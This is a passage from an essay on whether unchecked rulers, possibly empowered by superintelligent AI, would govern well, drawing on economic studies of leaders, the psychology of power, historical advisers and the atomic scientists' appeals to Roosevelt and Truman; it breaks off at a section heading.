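Abundance also makes it easier to dominate people. Obedience, flattery and religious conformity can come only from other people, so a ruler who wants them has a reason to interfere in everyone's life. Saparmurat Niyazov, who ruled gas-rich Turkmenistan until his death in 2006, gave his citizens free gas and electricity. He also renamed January after himself, put up a golden statue of himself that turned to face the sun, and reportedly ordered hospitals outside the capital to close. Some secure rulers give up power instead. King Jigme Singye Wangchuck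 of Bhutan abdicated in 2006 after preparing his rather reluctant subjects for parliamentary elections.

A ruler's ignorance can also be deliberate. Mao's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward in July 1959. Mao dismissed him, and the famine got worse. A ruler could just as easily order an AI adviser to stop raising objections.

Another objection is that people are decent largely because they depend on one another and care what others think. Economists use the dictator game to study something close to unchecked power on a tiny scale. One player receives some money and decides how much to give a stranger, who has no say. Christoph Engel pooled more than a hundred such studies in 2011 and found that players gave away 28 percent on average, though about a third gave nothing. But a change in the rules can greatly reduce this generosity. In a 2007 study by John List,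 only about one in ten players gave anything when they could also take up to $5 from the stranger.

Being watched may also affect how people use power. In *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2022) showed 140 people either a film about a mock prison, to arouse their desire for power, or a documentary about China. The participants then divided money between themselves and a girl in need, either in front of the experimenter or by putting a donation in a closed envelope. The film's effect on giving depended on whether the experimenter was present. Optimists can fairly reply that players lose every dollar they give away in these games, whereas the ruler optimists imagine would hardly notice the cost.

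### What happened to growth when leaders died

Games over a few dollars are a poor guide to how people govern countries. Economic growth is a crude measure of how well a ruler treats people, but it is available for many countries and decades. Comparing growth under different leaders can mislead, because leaders often lose power when the economy is bad. Jones and Olken avoided this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) by studying leaders who died in office from accidents or natural causes, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They found 57 suitable deaths between 1945 and 2000 and compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

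If leaders made no difference, growth should change about as much after a death as it does between other periods in the same country. In fact, the variance of the changes was 31 percent larger than normal. The size of the leaders' effect follows from

effect = σ × √((J − 1) / T)

where σ is the usual yearly variation in growth (6 percentage points), J is the ratio of the observed variance to the normal one (1.31), and T is the number of years in each period (5). The result is about 1.5, so a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year.

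Autocrats accounted for this result. For them the ratio was 1.62 and the effect was 2.1 points, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. In China, growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent after his death. The effect was strongest among autocrats who ruled without parties or a legislature, as one would expect if parties and legislatures limit how much harm or good a leader can do. But democracies also choose their leaders differently and remove bad ones more easily, and Jones and Olken could not fully separate these explanations.

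The study does not show that unchecked rulers are worse on average. Annual growth rose by 0.4 percentage points after autocrats died, which could easily be chance. A leader's time in office also did not predict how growth would change after the death. This is some evidence against Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt, at least for the economy. Unchecked rule seems mainly to make outcomes depend more on who the ruler is.

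The political scientists Berry and Fowler (2021) object that 57 deaths is a small sample, and that a sudden death may itself disrupt an economy. Their method shuffles the order of leaders' terms many times and checks whether the real order fits the outcomes better than the shuffled ones. This comparison matters because leaders can appear to affect outcomes even when they don't. When Berry and Fowler shuffled the terms of American mayors, the mayors still appeared to explain 61 percent of the variation in city employment. For national leaders, their test also found real effects, mainly outside democracies, so Jones and Olken's central result has held up fairly well.

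### Whether autocrats do more good or harm

In *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, Rizio and Skali (2020) used data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010 to look for autocrats whose countries grew significantly faster or slower than average. By chance, 2.5 percent of autocrats would fall in each group. The study found 3.3 percent in the fast group, not significantly more than chance, and 6.8 percent in the slow one. The successful autocrats had mostly inherited high growth, whereas growth fell when the unsuccessful ones took over.

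However, even in hindsight, average growth during a leader's term is a very noisy measure of what the leader contributed. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, adjusted for luck and for each country's usual growth, and found effects distinguishable from zero for only about 45 of 650 leaders. Autocrats were not overrepresented among them, because growth in autocracies is so erratic. Easterly's *Benevolent Autocrats* (2011) reports that growth varies far more within leaders' terms than between leaders, especially under autocracy.

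Restraints within an autocracy may matter more than whether a country is an autocracy. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) distinguishes autocracies with strong parties or other institutions from "personalist" ones, where an individual or a small elite holds power. Between 1961 and 2010, economic growth averaged 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.31 percent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 percent in personalist ones. After statistical adjustments, personalist regimes did significantly worse in three of the seven main comparisons and showed no clear difference in the other four, so the result depends on how one measures personal rule. It is still the most direct evidence that rulers govern worse when no colleague can restrain them. But it covers only income, which can grow quickly even under a ruler who jails his critics.

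### Whether power changes people

Psychologists usually study power by putting people in charge of others for an hour, or by asking them to remember a time when they had power. Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported in 2006 that people who had recalled having power were worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. When asked to draw an E on their foreheads, 33 percent of them drew it backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 percent of those who had recalled being powerless. Many Labs 3, a project that repeated well-known studies at 20 universities, tried another experiment from the same paper on about 3,000 people and found almost no effect.

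*When those who know do share* reports three experiments on whether powerful people keep useful information to themselves. Among participants who were focusing on their task, the powerful shared fewer important pieces of private information than the powerless in all three experiments, but the difference was statistically significant only in the first. On average, the powerless shared 1.71 pieces and the powerful 0.80 in the first experiment, compared with 1.62 and 1.15 in the second and 1.71 and 1.37 in the third.

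Experiments in which leaders control real money support the pessimists more. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let participants lead small groups and decide how to divide the group's earnings. Leaders with more followers and more options more often enriched themselves at the group's expense. Honest leaders were less likely to do this, but only at first.

Power may also amplify a person's existing tendencies. *Out of Control!?* describes work by Wisse and Rus, who found that people with power behaved more antisocially when they were thinking of themselves as individuals than when they were thinking of their ties to others. If that is right, how well power is used depends heavily on what kind of person takes it. None of these experiments lasted for years or made anyone truly safe from other people, so they barely test the hope that secure rulers would grow kinder.

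### Who reaches the top

Rulers are not a random sample of humanity. Suppose that 1 percent of people enjoy making others suffer, and that they are five times as likely as anyone else to reach the top. Their share among rulers would be

(5 × 0.01) / (5 × 0.01 + 0.99)

or about 5 percent. Most rulers would still be fairly normal people, but a one-in-twenty chance of a sadist with absolute power is alarming.

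Evidence is mixed on how much bad character helps people gain power. A meta-analysis led by Emily Grijalva in 2015 found that narcissists were somewhat more likely to become leaders but no better at leading. Karen Landay and colleagues found in 2019 that psychopathic traits helped people become leaders only very slightly. Cameron Anderson and colleagues measured students' personalities and found about 14 years later that those who had been selfish, combative and manipulative had gained no more power at work than the others. Their aggression had helped them, but they had lost support by being ungenerous.

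These studies mostly cover organisations in which people need others' goodwill to rise. Who seeks an office also depends on what it offers. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang found that Indian students who cheated in a dice game were more likely to want government jobs, while a similar study in Denmark, where officials are much less corrupt, found that honest students were more attracted to public service.

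Heads of government rarely take personality tests, so researchers ask experts to rate them. Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros reported in 2020 that experts rated autocratic leaders as less agreeable and more narcissistic and psychopathic than other politicians. Experts who dislike autocrats may exaggerate their faults, so these ratings are weak evidence. Still, anyone who seized control of a country with AI would have to want that power and be willing to deceive or overpower everyone else. A coup therefore probably selects for worse people than an election or a promotion does.

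### Few rulers and few moral views

Even a kind ruler can be badly wrong. In 1688, when most Europeans accepted slavery, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against it. A well-meaning ruler of the whole world would probably have shared the majority's view and could have kept slavery going indefinitely. Because nobody had such power, abolitionists could persuade churches, colonies and eventually parliaments one at a time.

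A larger number of rulers is more likely to include someone who notices such an error, but also someone willing to cause a catastrophe. Let p be the chance that a given ruler has a vital moral insight and persuades the rest, and q the chance that a given ruler would destroy everything. The chance that N independent rulers include at least one of the first kind and none of the second is

(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ) × (1 − q)ᴺ

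With invented values of one in 1,000 for p and one in 100,000 for q, the results are:

| Number of rulers | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | about 10% |
| 10,000 | about 90% |
| 100,000 | about 37% |

The best number of rulers depends on p and q, which nobody knows, and on whether one ruler could destroy everything before the others reacted. The formula also treats rulers as independent, but people who seized power together are unlikely to be. Twenty executives from one company, for example, might have nearly the same moral outlook.

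Rulers who share power may also bargain badly. From 1652, a single member of Poland-Lithuania's parliament could end a session by objecting, which helped to paralyse the state until its neighbours divided it up. But bargains can produce good that no ruler would pay for alone. Suppose each of 100 rulers values a dollar spent on relieving suffering only as much as two cents spent on his own projects. A single ruler with these values would spend nothing on relief. If all 100 contribute a dollar, each loses one dollar and gets relief he values at two. But as with Olson's union members, each would do better still by letting the others pay, so the rulers would need some way to enforce the deal.

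### Rulers who need nobody

All the rulers in these studies depended on soldiers, taxpayers and officials. A ruler who didn't need them would have less reason to exploit people, as optimists argue, but also less reason to keep them healthy and educated. History may therefore be a better guide to how such a ruler would treat opponents than to how he would treat people he didn't need.

Human power over other animals is perhaps the closest existing case of unchecked power, since animals cannot vote, strike or organise a revolt. Most people treat their pets kindly, but people also kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many after short lives in crowded sheds. Optimists can point out that farmers crowd animals to save money, which an immensely rich ruler would not need to do. However, many people in rich countries do not pay for better treatment even though they could easily afford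 it.

Jones and Olken found that more depends on the individual ruler in autocracies than in democracies. This probably also applies to rulers empowered by AI, because AI would remove restraints that even most dictators face. AI might also strengthen rulers who now lack the means to carry out their decisions. In the poorest countries, leaders' deaths had no detectable effect on growth, possibly because weak states limited what those leaders could do.

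Some countries have recovered from bad autocrats after those autocrats died, but this may not happen under a ruler with superintelligent AI. China changed course after Mao died, and Mozambique's economy, which shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel, grew by 2.4 percent a year after his death. A ruler with superintelligent AI might use it to develop medicine that lets him live far longer than either of them, and could order it to keep enforcing his wishes after he died.

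## How influence on a powerful person works and where it fails

If so much depends on who the ruler is, changing one person's mind could do a great deal of good. The influence claim turns this thought into an argument with four premises:

1. Someone will hold the power, whatever everyone else does.
2. Nobody can build or restore checks on that person in time.
3. Other people can change what that person does.
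4. Trying to do so does not make matters worse.

It is safe to assume that someone will hold the power if this means only that a few people lead any large organisation. But that leaves open who those people are and how many others they depend on, and both can change.

Whether there is time for checks on power depends on the case. Britain took almost a century to extend the vote to nearly all adults. Officials and workers stopped Kapp's coup in four days, but they were defending a state that already existed, which is much quicker than building new institutions. The belief that it is too late can also be self-fulfilling if it leads everyone who could build checks to seek access to the ruler instead.

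The second premise is also in tension with the third. People can usually influence a ruler because he needs something from them, such as work, money or approval. The freer a ruler is from checks on his power, the less he needs any of these.

### Plato in Syracuse and More at court

Plato hoped to improve a government by educating its ruler. *The Seventh Letter*, whose authorship scholars dispute, describes his visits to Syracuse, a Greek city in Sicily. On his first visit, at about forty, he won over Dion, a relative of the ruling family. When the young Dionysius II inherited power in 367 BC, Dion urged Plato to return. Plato had doubts, but he reasoned that he needed to persuade only one man to achieve everything he wanted. He was also ashamed to seem like someone who only talked and never acted.

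Within about four months, Dionysius accused Dion of plotting and exiled him. He kept Plato in the citadel and wanted to be known as his friend, but would not study seriously. Plato returned in 361 BC and got away only after friends in another city sent a ship for him. Dion later took Syracuse by force, and a companion had him murdered within a few years.

Plato thought an adviser should follow the same rule as a doctor, who first asks a patient to change the habits that are making him ill and stops treating him if he refuses. Plato tested Dionysius in a similar way by describing how much hard work philosophy required. Dionysius replied, in effect, that he already knew the important parts. Asking a ruler early on to do something difficult is still a good way to find out whether he wants to follow advice or just to have an adviser.

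In Book I of *Utopia* (1516), Thomas More presents a debate between himself and an invented traveller, Raphael Hythloday, about whether to advise kings. Raphael refuses to serve any king because he thinks kings care more about conquest than about governing well. The character More answers that a sailor should not abandon ship in a storm just because he cannot control the wind. He argues that a tactful adviser who chooses his moment can make things less bad even when he cannot make them good.

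Raphael thinks this can't work at court, where councillors must applaud the worst plans and faint praise is treated as close to treason. A decent man will either become like his colleagues or provide cover for them. As evidence of how courtiers behave, Raphael recalls arguing at a cardinal's table that England should stop hanging thieves. The other guests scorned the idea until the cardinal said it might be worth trying, and then they all praised it. But the story also counts against Raphael's view, because the cardinal did listen.

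More himself entered Henry VIII's service soon afterwards and became Lord Chancellor. He resigned in 1532 as the king broke with the pope, and Henry had him beheaded three years later.

### Whether good advice needs a good ruler

In chapter 23 of *The Prince*, Niccolò Machiavelli writes that a prince can guard against flatterers only by letting people know that the truth does not offend him, but that he loses respect if anyone may correct him. He advises the prince to choose a few wise men, let only them speak freely, and only when asked, and then decide alone. He concludes that good advice comes from a prince's wisdom and does not create it. If so, an adviser can help a sensible ruler avoid mistakes but cannot do much for a foolish one.

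The political philosopher Leo Strauss reopened the question in *On Tyranny* (1948), a study of a dialogue by Xenophon. In the dialogue, the poet Simonides advises Hiero, an earlier ruler of Syracuse, to award prizes himself, leave punishments to others, and use his mercenaries to protect the citizens. *On Tyranny and the Strauss-Kojeve Correspondences* (Chakravarty 2008) reads the advice about prizes and punishments as a way to hide the hateful side of tyranny, since nobody can remove it. Such advice could make a tyrant more secure without making anyone freer. Using the mercenaries to protect the citizens would be a real improvement, but Hiero could end it whenever he liked. Strauss accepted that a tyrant who listened to the wise could rule well, but thought this rarely happened.

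Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher who became a French trade official, was more hopeful. Frost (2023), in *Global Governance and Justice*, explains that Kojève thought philosophers had to enter politics, because someone who has convinced only himself cannot tell knowledge from madness. He also thought that rulers need ideas in turn, and that the test of both is their success in history. Kojève apparently acted on this view. *Kojève's letter to Stalin* cites a flatmate's memoir, in which Kojève said he was writing down predictions and advice for Stalin. The letter is lost, and nothing suggests that Stalin followed it.

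Success is a poor test of advice, since a ruler with a bad idea and a large army may well win. Kojève's theory also supports the influence claim less than his letter might suggest. According to Frost, Kojève believed that powerful people give up present benefits for an uncertain future only when forced. If so, an adviser could help a ruler pursue his aims but could not persuade him to give up power.

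### What an adviser can credibly say

Even an honest ruler has to wonder whether his advisers are slanting the facts. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information an adviser can convey when he knows something the decision-maker does not and the two want slightly different things.

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company must decide how long to delay a release, from 0 to 100 days. An adviser has studied the model and knows which delay would best serve the chief executive's aims. Before hearing the advice, the chief executive considers every length equally likely to be best. The adviser is more cautious and always wants a delay five days longer than the one that is best for the chief executive.

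If the chief executive believed every report, the adviser would add five days to each. The chief executive would expect this and subtract five, so the adviser would add ten, and so on. The chief executive can therefore never believe an exact figure, but can believe a vaguer message. With vaguer messages, the adviser could exaggerate only by suggesting a much longer delay than even the adviser wants.

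In the standard example, the right decision lies anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, and the adviser wants a decision that is higher by b, the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual decision and the one it wants. The possible truths divide into N ranges, and the adviser reports only which range contains the truth. The decision-maker then chooses the middle of that range. At the border between two ranges, the adviser must find the two resulting decisions equally good, or he would misreport cases near the border. This condition makes each range longer than the one before it by 4b. If the shortest range has length L, the lengths add up to

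N × L + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since L must be greater than zero, N distinct messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

A bias of five days in 100 is b = 1/20. Three messages give 2 × 3 × 2 / 20 = 0.6, which is below 1, but four give 1.2. The adviser can therefore say only that the right delay is under about 13 days, between 13 and 47, or over 47. The chief executive then chooses a delay of about 7, 30 or 73 days.

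If the adviser wants 25 days more, then b = 1/4. Two messages give exactly 1, but the value must be less than 1, so only one message is possible. The adviser would say the same thing whatever the truth was, and the chief executive would ignore it and wait 50 days. The table shows how quickly advice loses its value, assuming the two sides use the most informative messages available. Error means the average squared distance from the best decision for the chief executive.

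| Extra delay the adviser wants | b | Distinct messages | Share of the error that advice removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1/100 | 7 | 96% |
| 5 days | 1/20 | 3 | 81% |
| 10 days | 1/10 | 2 | 63% |
| 25 days | 1/4 | 1 | 0% |

Persuasion of this kind works best on people who already nearly agree. Advisers can correct a friendly ruler's mistakes about the facts, but a hostile ruler will discount whatever they say. The model also implies that an adviser known to favour caution can be quite precise when the danger is small but only vague when it is large, because the ranges get longer towards the adviser's preferred side.

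Advisers can escape this limit if they have evidence that the ruler can check, such as a test anyone can repeat. A ruler can also consult several advisers. Lu (2017) finds that it helps if their biases are small and point in opposite directions, although even then they would not reveal everything.

Control over information also works for people who want bad outcomes. In the summer of 1964, President Lyndon Johnson asked for the widest possible range of options on Vietnam. James Thomson, an East Asia specialist in the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, recalls in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) that the advisers converged on bombing the North and presented it alongside two options that nobody could seriously choose, in effect "blowing up the world" and running away. The advisers did influence the president, but they moved him towards a disaster. So even if others can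 change what a ruler does, that gives no reason to expect the change to be for the better.

### Argument, staffing, exit, reputation and money

The ruler's aims are fixed in the model, but in practice an argument can sometimes change them. In 1542 the friar Bartolomé de las Casas described to the emperor Charles V how Spanish settlers were killing and enslaving the people of the Americas. That year Charles issued laws that banned the enslavement of native people and stopped settlers from inheriting grants of their forced labour, which would gradually have ended the grants. Settlers in Peru revolted, and Charles had withdrawn the inheritance rule by the time they killed the viceroy. Las Casas had an advantage, because a moral argument is much easier to accept when it also suits one's interests, and Charles did not want the settlers to become a hereditary nobility that he could not control.

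Influence through staffing works more slowly. Whoever chooses a ruler's assistants largely determines what he hears when no outsider is in the room. Dion's enemies had the historian Philistus, a supporter of one-man rule, brought back from exile to counter Plato. In Washington, Thomson saw loyal "can-do guys" replace the Vietnam experts, who had grown steadily more pessimistic. This kind of influence lasts only as long as the ruler keeps the assistants chosen for him.

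In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a firm or government that is getting worse by leaving (exit) or complaining (voice). A complaint carries more weight if the person complaining might leave. But if leaving is too easy, those who care most about quality go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad partly because the customers most likely to demand better service had switched to lorries. Loyalty keeps people around long enough to complain, but a ruler can ignore a critic who will never leave.

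In March 2004 several senior American officials, including the head of the FBI, prepared to resign over a secret surveillance programme that the Justice Department considered partly unlawful. President George W. Bush changed the programme, and later wrote that he had thought of the uproar in 1973, when Richard Nixon lost his attorney general and deputy attorney general in one evening. Bush could not easily have replaced the officials without a scandal, and he faced an election in eight months. One person who leaves quietly, as some AI researchers have left their companies, has far less leverage unless the employer badly needs that person.

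A ruler's concern for his reputation gives respected outsiders some leverage too. Dionysius wanted people to think that Plato admired him, so Plato could withhold his approval. This leverage works only on rulers who care what a particular audience thinks, and those rulers can often find an audience that is easier to please.

Lenders and investors can ask for something in return for their money. The banker Jakob Fugger lent Charles V most of the money he spent to win election as emperor in 1519, and reminded him four years later that he could not have won without it. Charles then protected Fugger from a prosecution for monopoly. But in 1557 Charles's son Philip II suspended payments on the Spanish crown's debts, and the Fugger family lost heavily. Once a ruler has the money, the lender's influence depends mostly on whether the ruler will want to borrow again.

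The threat to leave, reputation and money all influence a ruler because he still needs other people. People can also influence him by giving him information he lacks. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence might need neither staff nor lenders, and could get better information from it than from any human adviser. People could then influence him only by argument, and he could ask the superintelligence for counterarguments. Influence is therefore likely to work best while a future ruler is still a politician or company head who needs votes, employees and investors. Checks on his power are also easiest to build at that stage.

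### Flattery

An adviser who needs to be invited back has a reason to agree with the ruler. If he praises every plan, the ruler learns nothing from his praise, as with the single message in the model. Outsiders may still think a serious person is keeping the ruler honest.

Advisers can argue that tact is different from flattery. The character More wanted to approach a king indirectly because advice does no good if nobody listens to it. Machiavelli's prince also has a selfish reason to want the truth, since he could lose his state through a mistake. That reason weakens as a ruler becomes more secure. Mao, for example, stayed in power after the famine that he had made worse by dismissing Peng Dehuai. If a ruler has not changed a decision because of something an adviser said after a year or two, he probably keeps the adviser for company rather than advice.

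### How advisers become captive

Capture is harder to notice, because a captured adviser may go on disagreeing. Thomson called the process "the domestication of dissenters". When George Ball, the undersecretary of state, began to doubt the war, his colleagues made him the official devil's advocate. They asked him to speak from time to time, and then they escalated the war. Ball could feel he had fought for what was right, and the others could feel they had heard the case against the war. Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he enjoyed being his own boss's "favorite dove".

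Hirschman added to Thomson's account that a licensed dissenter becomes predictable, so colleagues can discount his objections in advance. By joining the team, the dissenter also gives up his strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest.

Thomson describes a second mechanism, the "effectiveness" trap. Officials keep quiet about today's decision so that they keep their influence over a later, more important one, but the same reasoning applies to the later decision too. Hirschman noticed that the argument for staying gets stronger as policy gets worse, because a worse government seems to need a moderating voice more, so an official who follows it will never find a reason to leave.

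An adviser who stays can reply that things might have been worse without him. Thomson concedes that the war might have escalated faster if Ball had kept silent, and the Los Angeles Times (1993) called staying on in the hope of softening a bad policy "an honorable choice". Nobody can test what would have happened without Ball, so this reply is almost impossible to refute, but for the same reason it should not reassure an adviser very much. People who have already accepted several bad decisions are poor judges of whether the next one is too many. An adviser can do better by writing down, before taking the job, which decisions would make him resign, and giving the list to a friend outside who will hold him to it.

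### Lending a good name

Advisers can also make a policy look better than it is. Thomson found that the White House used its doubters to calm critics of the Vietnam War, because doubters were good at talking to them. One colleague, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three-quarters of his time on public relations, including many meetings with angry Quakers, clergymen and academics. Thomson himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

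An adviser who works in private lends the ruler less respectability, but the public cannot judge what he is doing. The argument that the ruler could easily find someone else to provide respectability is weaker when the adviser's value lies in his independence, which is scarce. An essay in Foreign Affairs on Robert McNamara, who stayed on as defence secretary despite his doubts about the Vietnam War, argues that silence also misleads citizens. If officials who disagreed were more willing to resign, people could be more confident that those who remained believed in the policy.

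### Time taken from building checks

Even an adviser who stays honest, independent and out of sight uses time that could have gone into building checks on power. Suppose a year of advising has a 2 percent chance of changing an important decision, which the ruler reverses after a year on average, while a year of campaigning has a 1 percent chance of passing a law that lasts ten years. The campaign is half as likely to succeed but produces five times as many expected years of protection. These numbers are invented, but a decision based on advice is usually easier to reverse than a law that courts enforce.

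The adviser can reply that not everyone is suited to campaigning, and that a scientist who knows the president may have a rare opportunity. Inside and outside pressure can also help each other. A minister who wants to make a concession can point to the protesters, and the protesters benefit from having an insider who knows which demand the government might accept. This reply is good as long as some people are actually protesting, but it fails if the people with the most talent and credibility all seek access, or if they give up public criticism to keep it.

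An adviser can avoid much of this conflict by using his influence to get the ruler to accept limits. Most rulers won't agree to this, but Bhutan's king did, without much pressure from his subjects. Plato came to a similar view after Syracuse. *The Seventh Letter* urges Dion's followers to put Sicily under laws instead of human masters, and to choose respected older men from all over Greece to write them. Plato adds that the winners of the civil war should obey those laws even more strictly than the losers.

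## What the atomic scientists achieved by appealing to leaders

The scientists who made the atomic bomb possible spent more than twenty years trying to influence the leaders who controlled it. Their record is the fullest historical test of whether influencing the powerful can steer a technology to good use, because they understood the weapon better than anyone and some of them could get a meeting with a president. Roosevelt and Truman were elected, but until August 1945 secrecy removed most of the checks on their use of the bomb, and few members of Congress knew it existed.

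### Einstein's letter to Roosevelt

In July 1939 the Hungarian physicists Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner visited Albert Einstein at his summer cottage on Long Island. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the two physicists feared that it was working on a bomb. Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August, warning that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs. He thought the bombs might be too heavy for aircraft to carry, and noted that the United States had little good uranium ore (Library of Congress 2020). He suggested that Roosevelt secure a supply of ore and appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists and help them raise money, partly from private donors.

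Alexander Sachs, an economist who had advised Roosevelt, delivered the letter in person on 11 October, according to the National Archives' notes to *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt* (1939). Eight days later, Roosevelt wrote in *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* (1939) that he had set up a board to investigate. The army and navy had provided $6,000 for materials by February 1940, according to the official history, Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, and the bomb eventually cost more than $1.8 billion.

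The large programme came after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Lyman Briggs, who chaired Roosevelt's committee, put their reports in his safe without showing them to the other members. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant flew to Washington to find out why nobody had answered, and with the American physicist Ernest Lawrence's help he got the message to Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research.

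Historians disagree about how much Einstein's letter mattered. Michael Stoff, in *The “Einstein Letter”*, calls it a tipping point, while Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, argues that Einstein mattered less than people suppose. The two-year delay supports Wellerstein's view. The letter probably gave a small research effort an earlier start, and the British findings and the war turned that effort into a weapons project. But Oliphant was also a scientist appealing to officials, and he succeeded partly because he had calculations they could check.

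Einstein got roughly what he asked for but came to regret it. The German programme never came close to producing a bomb, and he later said that he "would have never lifted a finger" if he had known this, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*.

### Bohr's proposal to approach Stalin

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped to Britain in 1943 and joined the project. He expected other countries to build bombs too, and thought an arms race would follow unless the wartime allies agreed on controls in advance. He wanted Roosevelt or an envoy to talk to Stalin before the bomb was ready, because a later offer might look like a threat. Under his plan, countries would open their laboratories and factories to one another.

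Bohr had excellent access to leaders. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British project, supported him. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, took his ideas to Roosevelt, who sounded encouraging. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, described Bohr's meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt in The New York Review of Books in 1964. At the first, Churchill bickered with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr hardly got to speak. Bohr then had a long interview with Roosevelt in late August 1944 and came away enormously encouraged.

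About three weeks later, in the *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire*, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" about the bomb, though Bohr had suggested telling Stalin, not the world. They agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration", and ordered enquiries to ensure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

*Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944), written that week, suggests how Bohr's message got lost. Bush found Roosevelt worried about security and anxious to know how Frankfurter had heard of the project. Bush believed that Bohr wanted to threaten Germany with the bomb and let Britain and America control it after the war, which was almost the opposite of Bohr's plan. Frankfurter's friendship with Roosevelt had got Bohr his meeting, but it also made Roosevelt suspicious of him.

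A clearer message might also have failed. *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) attributes Churchill's position to his "fervent desire for Anglo-American integration", and reports that he also rebuffed his own officials. Sharing the atomic secret only with Washington served that aim. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so approaching him would have revealed less than Churchill feared, but Oppenheimer saw nothing in Stalin's behaviour to suggest that an approach would have worked.

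Part of Bohr's warning reached the president through other officials. In September 1944 Bush and the chemist James Conant told the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, that secrecy would not last and that preventing an arms race would require international inspection. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, passed the first point on to the new president, Harry Truman, the following April. Stimson accepted the facts without drawing Bohr's conclusion from them. In May he still called the bomb the "master card" of American diplomacy in his diary, according to Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*. He argued for a direct approach to Moscow in September 1945, on his last day in office.

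### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

By the spring of 1945 Germany was almost beaten, and Szilard wanted to restrain the project he had helped to start. Einstein wrote him another letter of introduction to Roosevelt, who died before they could meet. Szilard then took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who refused to show it to Truman.

In June seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard and led by the physicist James Franck, wrote *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They argued against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island. If international control was possible, they reasoned, a surprise attack would destroy the trust it needed. If not, the United States should keep the bomb hidden for longer and extend its lead. This gave even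 a leader who cared only about American supremacy a reason to wait. The scientists expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

On 12 June Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save. The report did weigh American lives against the long-term danger, but it did not estimate how many might be saved. Stimson may never have read it, but Burr notes that an assistant summarised its arguments for him on 26 June.

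The Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on the bomb, had already recommended using it without warning. Its scientific panel consisted of Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, dated 16 June, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" and that scientists had no special competence in political problems. The government did listen to scientists, but those closest to it gave the opposite advice to Franck's group.

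The panel also wanted Truman to tell the Soviet Union and other allies about the bomb before using it, and the Interim Committee agreed that he should tell Stalin. At Potsdam in July, Truman mentioned to Stalin that he had a powerful new weapon, without saying what it was. Oppenheimer wrote that this "was carrying casualness rather far."

Szilard meanwhile circulated a petition. In the version of 3 July 1945, he asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. That version drew 59 signatures, but he never submitted it, according to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*. In the final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) and 69 colleagues asked for less. They wanted Truman to publish detailed surrender terms before any attack, and to weigh his moral responsibilities if Japan refused them.

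General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, insisted that the petition go through official channels. Compton sent it to Groves through Groves's deputy. Groves kept it until August, after the army had issued the order to drop the bombs. Stimson's office then filed it, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Oppenheimer had talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating it at Los Alamos. Groves looked for evidence to use against Szilard, and project officials later sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important".

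Szilard had softened his petition so much that Truman could have read it, largely satisfied it, and still bombed Hiroshima as planned. The Allies published surrender terms on 26 July, and Japan's prime minister said his government would ignore them. Szilard could have objected that the terms did not mention the emperor's future.

### Whether Truman made a decision at all

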